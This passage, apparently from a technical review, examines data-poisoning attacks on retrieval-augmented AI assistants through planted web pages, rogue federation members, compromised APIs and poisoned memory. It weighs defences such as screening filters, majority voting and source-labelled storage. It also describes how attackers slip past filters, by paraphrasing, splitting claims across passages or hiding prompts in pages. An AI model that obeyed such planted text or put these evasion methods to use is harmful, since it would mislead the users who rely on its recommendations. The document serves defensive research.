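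C = top-k(L₁(q) ∪ L₂(q) ∪ … ∪ L_n(q))

A dishonest member of a federation has an advantage over someone who plants web pages because it sees the question before it replies. It can write a passage for that question and return honest results whenever it suspects a test. If the coordinator trusts the relevance scores that members report, the attacker can claim a high one. The coordinator can prevent this by rescoring every passage, but a passage written for the question will probably still score well.

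The coordinator could also reserve an equal number of places for each member. With five members and ten places, a rogue member could supply at most two passages, but both would be guaranteed a place.

An attacker can get a false claim into a shared repository without having access to it. Suppose the partner company's own assistant reads the planted page about plant A and saves a summary in the repository. The purchasing assistant then finds the claim both on the web and under a trusted partner's name, so it appears to have two independent sources even though both copies come from the same attacker.

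There is little evidence about this route, and much of the concern is inferred from how these systems work. In the laboratory attacks on a corpus, the attacker could not see each question and tailor a reply to it, as a federation member can. Pereira and colleagues came closer when they poisoned both copies of a duplicated database, but they chose the false text in advance.

Zhang and colleagues found 181 editable pages that turned up repeatedly for STORM, Co-STORM or both. Of these, 37 turned up repeatedly for both, so a single edit to one of them could affect users of both systems. They also simulated an attacker who posts throughout a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums. STORM then retrieved altered text in 90.3% of runs and named the invented entity in 51.4%, compared with 76.2% and 37.1% when they altered a single page.

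False contributions to Wikipedia can last for years. The same researchers recount that one editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, and nobody exposed them for more than a decade, until 2022. Many systems import Wikipedia, and any that did so during those years could have taken in the fake articles, even though the hoax was not an attack on AI.

Dark Sourcery exploits trust in shared sites in a similar way. When a university lets many people post under its web address, each post gains some credibility from the university's reputation, even one that gives a false phone number for an airline.

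### External APIs

An API's provider controls what each reply contains, so the possible attackers are a dishonest provider, an employee, an intruder on its servers and anyone who can supply it with false data. The assistant treats the reply as a current record and often has nothing to compare it with. The purchasing assistant can look up several web pages about plant A, but only one service reports the plant's stock.

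A compromised API can remove facts as well as add them. Let R be the set of facts in the honest reply, O the facts the attacker omits and I the facts the attacker inserts. The assistant receives

R′ = (R \ O) ∪ I

where R \ O means R without the facts in O. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that one warehouse has no units of part K and a second has 400. An attacker could insert a note that vendor B is the approved replacement, omit the second warehouse, or replace 400 with 0. Each change pushes the buyer towards vendor B.

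The usual definition of poisoning covers only insertion, in which an attacker adds documents to a store. Omission may be the hardest form to detect, because every statement left in the reply is true and a filter for false or suspicious text has nothing to flag.

An honest API can also pass on somebody else's false claim, as a search API does when it returns a poisoned page. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is relevant to both cases, because their software altered a search API's replies to imitate edits to web pages. Their simulated attacker was weaker than a dishonest provider, because the planted text appeared only when the search returned the chosen page, while a provider could add it to every reply. If every agent received the text and was as easily persuaded as before, the agents would name the invented entity in roughly 38–51% of reports, rather than 22–37%.

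In another test, researchers at the marketing firm Fractl placed a fake company beside five real ones in simulated search results. Six of the nine models they tested recommended the fake company in 94–100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left the company out and explained that it could not verify it.

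These rates are higher than in the deep-research experiment, perhaps because the fake company was one of only six options. The result for Claude Fable 5 shows that a current model can require more than an appearance in a search reply before it recommends a business. This caution is less useful with a private API, because a model may notice that a company has no public record but cannot check a warehouse's stock in the same way.

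Both experiments tested claims inserted into search results, so they don't show how often an assistant would notice a missing warehouse or a changed stock figure, which are probably the more natural attacks on a business API.

### When the claim outlives its source

A false claim can remain in systems that have read it after the original page is removed. Globes reports that cached copies of Dark Sourcery posts, on sites such as archive.org, still supply AI systems after the originals are gone. An agent's memory is harder to correct than a web archive because it is private. A researcher who finds every public copy of a false phone number still cannot see which assistants have saved it.

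In the purchasing example, a month after the attacker deleted the planted page, the assistant could retrieve its saved summary, d3, and recommend vendor B again. A new web search would not find the page that the advice was based on.

Memory also gives the attacker more chances. If each report has a probability p of containing the false claim, and the assistant saves every report, the probability that at least one of n independent reports puts the claim in memory is

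1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 10% rate from the supplement experiment, the probability of at least one successful attack across ten reports would be about 65%. The true figure could be lower because real reports on similar questions are not fully independent. But even an attack that usually fails can leave a lasting trace in a system that keeps everything it stores.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario that the security company Forcepoint built in 2026. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom states that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider and that assistants should always recommend it. The software that extracts the text does not distinguish hidden words from visible ones, so the assistant saves the claim as a fact. A month later, an airline cancels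 the user's flight, and the assistant suggests calling ABC Travel Support. The scenario is not a pure case of data poisoning because the hidden text combines a false fact with an instruction.

MINJA, an attack that its developers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, provides some experimental evidence on memory poisoning. The attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory and only submits ordinary-looking queries, which lead the agent to save poisoned records. Across three models, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the attack then achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. However, as TechRadar notes, a later study of agents that handle health records pointed out that these results came from idealised conditions. MINJA also relies on user queries, so its success rates do not apply directly to false claims from web pages.

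Some companies have apparently begun to hide marketing prompts that tell an AI assistant to remember a particular company as a trusted source, according to a search-marketing specialist in The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026). These prompts plant instructions rather than false facts, but they can have the same lasting effect on recommendations.

Users who check their assistant's memory may still miss such an entry, since "ABC Travel Support is the official provider" may look the same as one their employer supplied. Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with a record of its source, the source's type and whether the user confirmed the memory.

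## The case for screening content

If a filter blocks a false claim before it reaches the model, there is nothing to clean up. Had a filter rejected the planted page about plant A, the purchasing assistant would not have recommended vendor B or saved that recommendation in a summary. Pruning and starting again happen later, when the system may already have drawn conclusions from the claim.

Screening also works where nobody has kept records of sources. A company that has imported documents for ten years may not know where half of them came from, but most filters need only the text. Many can be added between an existing retriever and model without retraining either. RAGDefender, the filter in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), also needs no extra calls to a language model. *RAGuard*, by contrast, trains the retriever on synthetic false documents so that it ranks poisoned passages lower.

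Most published filters examine passages after retrieval because, as *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues, checking every document in a large and constantly changing collection is impractical. A planted page therefore stays in the store, and the filter has to catch it every time a question retrieves it. If the filter does, the assistant never draws a conclusion from the page.

### The signals filters use

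**Odd wording.** Some attacks add near-gibberish to a passage to manipulate the retriever. A filter can detect this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a passage of n tokens, it calculates the average

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter then rejects passages that score higher than, say, 99% of genuine ones. This is little use against false text written by a language model, which is usually fluent. When Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set such a threshold using the small model GPT-2, it missed every one of *PoisonedRAG*'s own passages for Natural Questions.

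The attack passages in *PoisonedRAG* begin with the target question, which genuine pages rarely do. The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) checks for unusual similarity to the question. It also splits each passage in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, because a sudden change may mark where two kinds of text were joined.

**Clusters.** Attackers often plant several passages that support the same false answer. Deleting exact duplicates did nothing to reduce *PoisonedRAG*'s success, because a language model had worded each passage differently. Their vectors are still close together, however. Jiao and colleagues examined 900 sets of retrieved passages and found that in 896 of them the planted passages were closer to one another than to the genuine ones. Their filter, GuardRAG, groups the passages by vector and gives each group of three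 or more a suspicion score:

S = r · log(m + 1) / σ

Here r is the similarity between the question and the group's centre, m is the number of passages in the group, and σ is their average distance from the centre. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. With this filter in place, *PoisonedRAG*'s standard attack, which plants five passages per question, had an average success rate across six models of 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. The filter also removed 3–10% of the genuine passages retrieved.

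Honest sources can agree closely too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to an unpoisoned store, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine passages, up from 11.4%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If several trade papers report a real plant closure, GuardRAG may treat their agreement as a sign of an attack, while a voting defence would count it as confirmation.

A language model can check a passage for contradictions with other passages or with what the model learned in training. This is more specific than asking a model whether a passage looks malicious. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that asking this was highly effective against planted instructions but almost useless against the false documents created for the paper.

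The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) also covers filters that look for passages with a disproportionate influence on the answer. Since every signal misses some attacks, developers often combine several. *Semantic Chameleon* cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

### TRIS, a filter in three stages

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these signals. The system starts with the retriever's 50 highest-ranked passages.

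1. **Clustering.** A second embedding model converts the passages into new vectors, and TRIS sorts them into three clusters. It keeps the largest and drops the rest, unless there is no clear majority.
2. **Overlap.** TRIS compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each remaining passage. One measure is the Jaccard similarity, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two sets of tokens. TRIS discards the passage if this measure, or a similar one for two- and three-word sequences, exceeds 0.8.
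3. **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, then judges whether each passage's claim is compatible with its answer. TRIS drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts the answer and contains no evidence of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The consistency check is slow, so by default TRIS runs it only when clustering and overlap disagree. The main test used GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 questions per dataset and five planted passages per question.

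| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Accuracy, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Accuracy under attack, no filter | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Accuracy under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

This is a large improvement, though accuracy remained 2, 16 and 6 points below what it was without an attack. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the HotpotQA gap to the consistency check, which they believe removed good evidence. But all three gaps are close to the share of questions on which the attack still succeeded, so the remaining poisoned content could explain most of the loss.

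TRIS also discards genuine passages. In a later test with differently worded poison, its clustering removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages on Natural Questions and 14 on HotpotQA. At most five of the 50 were planted, and about half of those remained, so TRIS discarded roughly 15 and 12 of about 45 genuine passages. This loss is acceptable when many passages contain the answer, but the purchasing assistant has only one document showing that part K comes solely from plant A.

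On Natural Questions, the overlap check alone reduced attack success to 4%, compared with 33% for clustering alone and 68% for the consistency check alone. But it depended on the attacker copying the question. When the researchers paraphrased the question instead, the retriever still found nearly all the planted passages, and the overlap check removed almost none of them. With both clustering and the overlap check running, the paraphrased attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items and 44% of HotpotQA items.

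Running the consistency check on every question lowered the Natural Questions figure to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. It also added 16–19 seconds per question, which may be acceptable for a large purchase order but not for ordinary search.

The check relies on what the model learned in training. The researchers tried ten questions about events after that training, and the check was inconclusive on all of them. It therefore removed no genuine passages, but it could not have caught a false one either.

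### Why fluent falsehoods get through

The main objection to screening is that a fluent false claim looks like a true one. Xu and colleagues call this a "signal mismatch" because attackers now write natural, relevant passages, while many filters still screen for anomalies.

High scores in published tests do not prove that a filter works, because it may have learned to spot quirks in the test poison. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of defences. In eight, they confirmed that the poison contained the target question word for word. In five others, the poison had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length, and in one of these, word count alone separated poison from genuine passages almost perfectly. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages the defence removed at the threshold it used.

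The researchers then deleted the copied question from *PoisonedRAG*'s passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of them.

| Filter | Poison missed, question included | Good passages lost | Poison missed, question deleted | Good passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Perplexity and similarity to the question | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
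| Near-duplicate removal | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| RAGDefender (clusters) | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage (clusters) | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |

The filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, which combines perplexity with similarity, became much less effective once the poisoned passages no longer contained a copy of the question. The two cluster filters remained more effective because the attacker was still planting five similar passages per question. TrustRAG had a low miss rate, but in another test, on financial documents, its first stage removed 66.5% of the good passages while missing under 1% of the poison.

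These tests were small, with 40 questions per store, and Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of the filters. They also ran the released code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. With the question deleted, TrustRAG's code removed 98% of the poison and 12% of the good passages, which is close to the result in the table.

### Altered numbers in tax documents

A changed number is especially hard to detect because the rest of the passage can be genuine. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) considers an insider who alters dollar amounts in US government documents. Checking signatures would not stop this person, who can validly sign the altered version.

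The store contained 2,742 passages from five US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publications. Patil chose 86 amounts that appeared in at least two passages and altered each in five ways, by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or by subtracting about 3% to imitate an earlier year's value. A filter that compared only embeddings missed 351 (81.6%) of the 430 resulting attacks. RAGShield, which extracts the amounts and compares them directly, caught all 430.

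In a second test of 100 attacks on a smaller collection, the embedding-only filter missed 79% and Patil's versions of three published defences missed 88–90%. RAGShield again caught every attack. The paper's abstract gives the 79–90% range as the miss rate for embedding-based defences on "the same attacks", although it comes from this second test.

Embeddings miss these changes partly because of how models build them. Many models average the vectors of a passage's tokens. If a number takes up t of the passage's n tokens, and changing it moves each of those tokens' vectors by at most B, then the passage's vector moves by at most

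‖f(d′) − f(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) · B

where d is the original passage and d′ the altered one. The limit does not depend on the amount of money involved. Patil presents this as a theorem, but it assumes that changing a number leaves the other tokens' vectors alone, which is not strictly true of modern embedding models. The measurements still support the conclusion. Raising a deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the two passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, and across 174 altered passages, large changes moved the vector no further than small ones.

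Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found a similar weakness in 13 embedding models. In one example, the model should place a question about who owns more than 15% of a company closer to a statement about a 20% stake than to one about a 5% stake. Average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. The researchers think the reason is that training focuses on the overall meaning of sentences and tends to neglect details such as numbers. Better embeddings could reveal that two passages differ, but not which one is correct.

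RAGShield uses pattern-matching rules to extract each amount along with what it refers to, for example the standard deduction for a single filer. It then looks up the same item in a registry of amounts from other sources and calculates

κ = (other sources that give the same amount) / (all other sources that give an amount)

If a new document puts the deduction at $15,500 and three others put it at $15,000, κ is 0 and RAGShield blocks the passage. RAGShield marks an amount as suspicious if it disagrees with even one other source. It also flags changes made outside an agency's usual update season.

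This check works only if the other sources are right. In the IRS test they always were, because Patil built the registry from the genuine documents and altered only amounts that appeared more than once. If an amount appears in just one place, the registry has nothing to compare it with. If the only other source is false, RAGShield will flag the true amount.

Patil also tested a registry with three sources. The detection rate was 83% with either none or one of them poisoned, 87.5% with two, and 46% with all three. The 87.5% figure is not reassuring, because the system may have been flagging the correct amounts.

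The extraction rules are another weak point. They missed amounts written in words, abbreviated as "$15.5K" or expressed as a percentage of the previous year's figure. These formats accounted for all 43 successful evasions in 139 attempts. It is unknown how many good passages would be wrongly rejected, because the test for false alarms used Wikipedia passages without any government figures, so the comparison never ran.

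A registry could protect the purchasing assistant from a false list price if several suppliers' documents gave the real one, but not from a false stock level, since only one API reports stock.

### What to rely on screening for

Screening reliably catches crude or repetitive attacks, such as passages that copy the question or several that make the same claim in similar words. It can also catch altered figures when the system can extract them and has honest sources to compare them with. These checks can be fast. TRIS's clustering and overlap stages together add about 12 milliseconds per question. Before turning on a filter, operators should measure how many good passages it removes from their own documents, because the loss varies so much between collections.

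A single well-written false document is much harder to stop. It forms no cluster, and GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three passages. Bin Munir and colleagues traced most of the remaining successful attacks on HotpotQA to passages that imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. An attacker can also split a falsehood across passages that each seem harmless. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this and succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions items despite a filter that monitors the model's attention to each passage.

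Attackers can also adapt to a particular filter. When Jiao and colleagues let a simulated attacker use feedback from GuardRAG to choose its passages, attacks succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for an attacker who split the poisoned passages into two groups.

Even a low miss rate matters if the system saves its answers. Attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 3% of the time against TRIS. At that rate, an attacker targeting 100 questions could expect to leave about three false answers in the assistant's memory.

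## The case for outvoting bad sources

A filter has to recognise false passages, but a well-written one may contain no sign that it is false. Voting works without identifying the false passages, provided that most of the retrieved passages are accurate and the system combines them so that a few cannot decide the answer. For example, a false report that plant A has closed may be fluent, detailed and plausible, but it still counts as one report against several that describe the plant as open.

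To defeat outvoting, an attacker has to control more of the sources rather than write better passages, which is hard when the sources have different owners. A defender can sometimes also prove that the answer stays correct as long as at most k′ passages are bad, whatever those passages contain. A filter that looks for suspicious features cannot provide this guarantee.

### One answer per passage

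*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first RAG defence with a certified guarantee of robustness to corrupted passages. An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can discredit the others. RobustRAG asks the model the same question once per passage, so that each false passage can corrupt only one reply, and then combines the replies.

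For multiple-choice questions, combining the replies means taking a majority vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and the attacker controls one, which has pushed out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. Nine honest votes remain. If v₁ of them go to the leading answer and v₂ to the runner-up, the leader is certain to win when

v₁ − v₂ > k′

because k′ bad passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. A split of six to three is safe against one bad passage. A split of five to four is not, since the attacker can force a tie.

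Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can take many forms. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each reply, counts how many replies contain each one and discards the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. A second version adds up each possible next token's probability across the separate prompts, so one bad passage can change any total by at most 1.

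The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 100 questions per dataset, with ten Google Search passages for each question. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current news.

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Guaranteed accuracy, one bad passage in ten |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

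A guaranteed accuracy of 36% means that for 36% of questions the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes. The system may still answer many of the others correctly. In the researchers' tests, an actual poisoning attack succeeded on 5–12% of Natural Questions items, compared with 37–38% for an undefended system. The defense lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points when there was no attack, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

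The guarantee weakens as k′ grows and disappears when five of the ten passages are bad. It depends on the share of bad passages among those retrieved, which can be far higher than their share of the store. When planted passages fill nearly all the places in the context, as they did in *PoisonedRAG*, a vote returns the attacker's answer. RobustRAG is suited to defending against an attacker who can get one or two pages into the search results, and some other measure has to keep the number that low.

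Reading passages separately also prevents the model from combining them. The purchasing assistant can conclude that plant A's closure makes part K unavailable only by reading the partner's document together with the web page. Isolation would block the attacker's false conclusion here, but it would also block the same conclusion if the plant really had closed. The researchers tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and voting on each. The assistant would first ask which plant makes part K, then whether that plant is open.

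Keeping the prompts separate is essential. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that agents sharing the same corrupted context can amplify the poison, so adding agents is not enough to defend against it. It also notes that each of RobustRAG's separate prompts still contains raw, possibly poisoned text.

### Finding the majority before answering

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for the majority first and call the main model only once. Their method, published in August, uses a separate embedding model. This model processes the question alone, which gives a vector h₀, and then the question together with each passage i, which gives hᵢ. The difference

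δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

represents what the passage changed. RAGSentinel keeps the dimensions that respond most, shrinks unusually large differences and subtracts the average, which removes what the passages share simply because they are on the same topic. Call the result zᵢ. The centre of the group is its geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages:

c = argminₓ Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

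One extreme passage can shift an ordinary average a long way, but a minority of extreme passages has only a limited effect on the geometric median. RAGSentinel scores each passage by its angle to the geometric median and its closeness to its nearest neighbours. It drops the outliers and gives the main model at most half of the passages, starting with those closest to the consensus.

Quan and colleagues prove that the model will receive half of the retrieved passages, none of them poisoned, under three assumptions. These are that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, that the genuine ones lie close together, and that every poisoned passage lies far enough from every genuine one. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's, which places no conditions on what the attacker writes. The proof also doesn't show that the model's answer will be right. An operator cannot check the last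 two assumptions without already knowing which passages are poisoned.

The second assumption is very demanding. Subtracting the average makes the zᵢ add up to zero, so if one of ten passages is poisoned, the mean of the nine genuine ones is a ninth as far from zero as the poisoned one. The theorem then applies only if no two genuine passages differ by more than about 9% of the poisoned passage's distance from zero.

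Search results rarely agree that closely. In one of the paper's worked examples, a question about retirement accounts retrieved some genuine pages that listed questions without answering them. One of these scored further from the consensus than a poisoned page did, which could not happen if the theorem's conditions held. RAGSentinel still removed both poisoned pages. (Some scores in the worked examples exceed 2, the most the published formula allows, so they may come from a different version of it.)

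The measured results are therefore better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem. They come from tests of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of three datasets. With one poisoned passage among ten, *PoisonedRAG*'s attack succeeded on 32–61% of questions without a defence, 3–34% with RobustRAG and 3–11% with RAGSentinel. RAGSentinel also took about a third as long as RobustRAG. Attackers who knew the method and picked the least conspicuous of 50 candidate passages still succeeded only 3–11% of the time.

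Without any attack, RAGSentinel reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy by at most 5 points, but it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's by 7 points on Natural Questions, 14 on MS-MARCO and 15 on HotpotQA. This loss applies to all questions, most of which are not under attack.

Protection also declined well before the attacker had a majority. These figures are averages over the three datasets:

| Poisoned passages among ten | Accuracy | Attack success |
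|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 44% | 36% |

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, apply the majority rule to groups of passages. Their method forms every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved, or a sample of them, and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. With ε bad passages, the clean groups are in the majority only if

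C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. This is stricter than requiring most passages to be honest. With ten passages in pairs, two bad passages leave 28 clean pairs out of 45, but three leave only 21. In groups of three, even two bad passages are too many, because they leave 56 clean groups out of 120.

On MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG held attack success to 1% and reached 71% accuracy. It provably limits how far the attacker can move the combined embedding, but this does not guarantee a correct answer.

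### Several stores at once

An assistant can also search several stores at once and merge their ranked lists. Reciprocal rank fusion, an established method in search, ignores the relevance scores, which a rogue store could inflate, and uses only each item's position:

score(d) = Σ 1/(60 + rᵢ(d))

Here rᵢ(d) is the position of item d in store i's list, counting from zero, and the sum covers every store that returned d. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' memory stores that uses this rule by default.

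One rogue store can add at most 1/60, or about 0.0167, to an item's score. An item that one honest store ranks first and another ranks second gets 1/60 + 1/61, or about 0.033. Any item that two stores each rank in their top 60 outscores an item that only one store returned.

Munirathinam tested the rule with two honest stores and one rogue store on 20 queries, each with two correct memories. The rogue store put up to 50 false items at the top of its list. With reciprocal rank fusion, recall@5, the share of the correct memories that reached the merged top five, stayed at 1.000 however many false items the rogue store returned. When the system instead ranked items by their highest raw score from any store, recall@5 fell to 0.500 as soon as the rogue store returned five false items, and false items took four of the five places.

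The experiment confirms little beyond the arithmetic. The collection held only 50 synthetic memories, and the honest stores always ranked the correct ones first. Real stores miss correct memories and rank results differently from one another, which would narrow the margin.

The protection fails once there are as many rogue stores as honest ones, because an attacker can make the rogue stores agree exactly, while honest stores with different indexes usually don't. If two rogue stores both rank the same false item first, it scores 1/60 + 1/60, or 0.0333. If one honest store ranks the correct item first and the other ranks it second, that item scores 0.0331 and loses.

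A single rogue store may be enough to push a false item to the top if honest stores already hold it. Suppose two honest stores have both imported the false page about plant A and rank it at position 10. It scores 2/70, or 0.0286, which is less than the 0.033 of a correct item they both rank near the top. If the rogue store then ranks the false page first, the page's score rises to 0.045 and it outranks the correct item. Munirathinam acknowledges this kind of attack but did not test it, and suggests as defenses signed replies from each store and a minimum number of stores that must return an item.

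memorywire creates a similar problem by writing each new memory to every store by default. If the purchasing assistant saves its summary recommending vendor B, all the stores will later return that summary, and the fusion rule will count their agreement as strong support. The rule cannot correct this because every store is correctly returning what the assistant saved. In separate work, Munirathinam tests how to clean up such a store, using a benchmark called PurgeBench.

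### Copies that look like witnesses

Counting sources makes sense only if they are independent. If three sources each have a 70% chance of being right and make their errors independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though all three agree. The main objection to voting is that sources may only appear to be independent. This applies to honest sources as well as planted ones, since newspapers reprint agency reports and websites copy one another.

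Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a precise test for whether a further report adds anything. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports already received and Z a new one. The new report is redundant if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

which means that anyone who has R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

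Reports from the same origin are not always completely redundant, since two readers of a long document may notice different things. Bara discusses a rule by Wu that allows for this. If m reports have a correlation of ρ, they count as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports. With ρ at 0.7, 32 reports are worth about 1.4, and no number of further copies can raise the total above 1.43.

Bara then measured the effect in more than 20,000 calls to a language model, using synthetic documents. One method combined the reports as if they were independent. With a single report, its stated range of uncertainty contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports drawn from the same document, that fell to 26.3%, because each report narrowed the range while adding little information. The problem went away when the reports came from 16 separate origins.

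An AI system can easily create this problem for itself. If the purchasing assistant asks five agents to each summarize the planted page, it gets five reports that plant A has closed, all based on that one page.

Bara proves that no method can reliably detect copies in general from the text of the reports alone. Independent witnesses to the same event may write nearly identical reports, and copies of one report may look very different. In Bara's experiment, the number of groups that a duplicate detector found changed by about 1.4 on average when the reports were made to look more or less alike, but by only 0.04 when the number of real origins changed fourfold.

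Varied wording helps the attacker in a second way. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave a 72-billion-parameter model ten passages per question, six of them planted. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of 500 questions when the six were near-identical copies, and to 22.8% when they made the same claim in different words. With near-identical copies, it usually declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's, so repetition alone was less effective than apparent corroboration.

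A filter that compared the words in the passages caught every group of identical copies and none of the varied ones. A filter that compared embeddings caught 98.6% of the varied groups at a similarity threshold of 0.90, but it also flagged 12.1% of pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced these false alarms to 0.2%, but the filter then caught only 2.0% of the varied groups.

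### Merging pages before counting them

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), released in November, is meant to remove copies before counting sources. It breaks each page into short runs of consecutive words, called shingles, and compares the sets from different websites. If two pages share at least 55% of their four-word shingles, for example, it treats them as one origin. Three other similarity measures can also trigger a merge. The software then compares the number of origins with the number it requires, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be and what the agent intends to do with the claim. A high-risk claim that appears on three websites fails if all three carry the same news agency story.

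In the main test, Epistemic Guard correctly merged all 45 sets of three mirrored pages. Maxwell then rewrote pages more and more heavily, with 50 sets at each level.

| Change to the copies | Sets merged into one origin |
|---|---|
| New dateline or footer | 100% |
| About 15% of the words edited | 100% |
| About 30% of the words edited | 40% |
| About 45%, with clauses restructured | 0% |
| More than 80%, rewritten as a summary | 0% |

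This helps against ordinary syndication, where websites reprint a story with few changes. It does little against an attacker, who can ask a language model for ten versions of the report about plant A and post each on a different site. Epistemic Guard would then count ten origins. Looser thresholds would catch more of these versions, but they would also merge more honest reports that happen to use similar language. Maxwell's tests do not measure how often honest reports are already merged.

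A better approach is to ask where each source got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges whether a search agent's sources are independent. The judge has to trace each cited source's support for the main claim back to its "evidence root" and pass the answer only if there are at least two different roots, so ten articles that cite the same press release would count as one.

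This would catch paraphrased copies that credit their source, which shingles cannot do. But the judge relies on what the pages disclose. An attacker can write in one version that a reporter visited the closed plant and in another that a former employee described the closure, and the two will appear to have separate origins. Detecting the shared origin requires a record that the attacker did not write.

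### When only one source has the fact

Voting favours what many sources repeat, but the purchasing assistant has only one source each for who makes part K and how much is in stock. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a fact that only the partner's store returns scores at most 0.0167, so it ranks below any item that two other stores both place in their first 60, even if that item is barely relevant to the question.

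RobustRAG requires a similar choice about how many replies must contain a keyword for it to be kept. In its usual settings for short answers, the minimum is 0.2n, up to a limit of 3, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If six or more of the ten passages produced one, a keyword needs at least two replies, so a true fact found in only one passage is lost. If five or fewer did, one reply is enough, so a single planted passage can also get its keyword through.

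RAGSentinel discards about half of the passages even when none is poisoned, and those it keeps are not necessarily the most informative. In its worked example from HotpotQA, the question was which television network had broadcast a particular episode. The passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love. The model still answered correctly because RAGSentinel also kept the passage that named the network, although that passage was further from the consensus.

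News presents the same difficulty. If plant A closes, older pages that describe it as open will outnumber the first accurate report. A vote will reject that report until other sources repeat it, so a buyer may place an order that nobody can fill. For the same reason, false claims about recent changes, which are the most effective kind against stronger models, should be less effective against a vote.

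Some systems address this by giving sources unequal weight. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen et al.) prioritizes more reliable documents and still proves a guarantee against a limited number of corrupted ones. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to score the credibility of several collaborating sources. With enough weight, the partner's repository could outvote any number of anonymous web pages about part K. An intruder who gained access to that repository would then have the same advantage.

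## The case for storing claims apart by source

A filter or a vote has to stop a false claim when it arrives or when a question retrieves it, and there may be little evidence against the claim by then. The evidence often comes later, for example when a plant's owner denies a reported closure or a security firm reports that someone hacked the website that announced it. An operator who assumes that some false claims will get in, and labels each feed's claims from the start, can still act on that later evidence.

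Storing claims apart by source requires less knowledge than screening or voting. The operator only has to learn that a source is bad, not which of its claims are false. A fluent falsehood that no other source mentions is the hardest kind to filter or outvote, but the operator can withdraw it as easily as a clumsy one. The operator can also restore the source's claims if it turns out to be honest.

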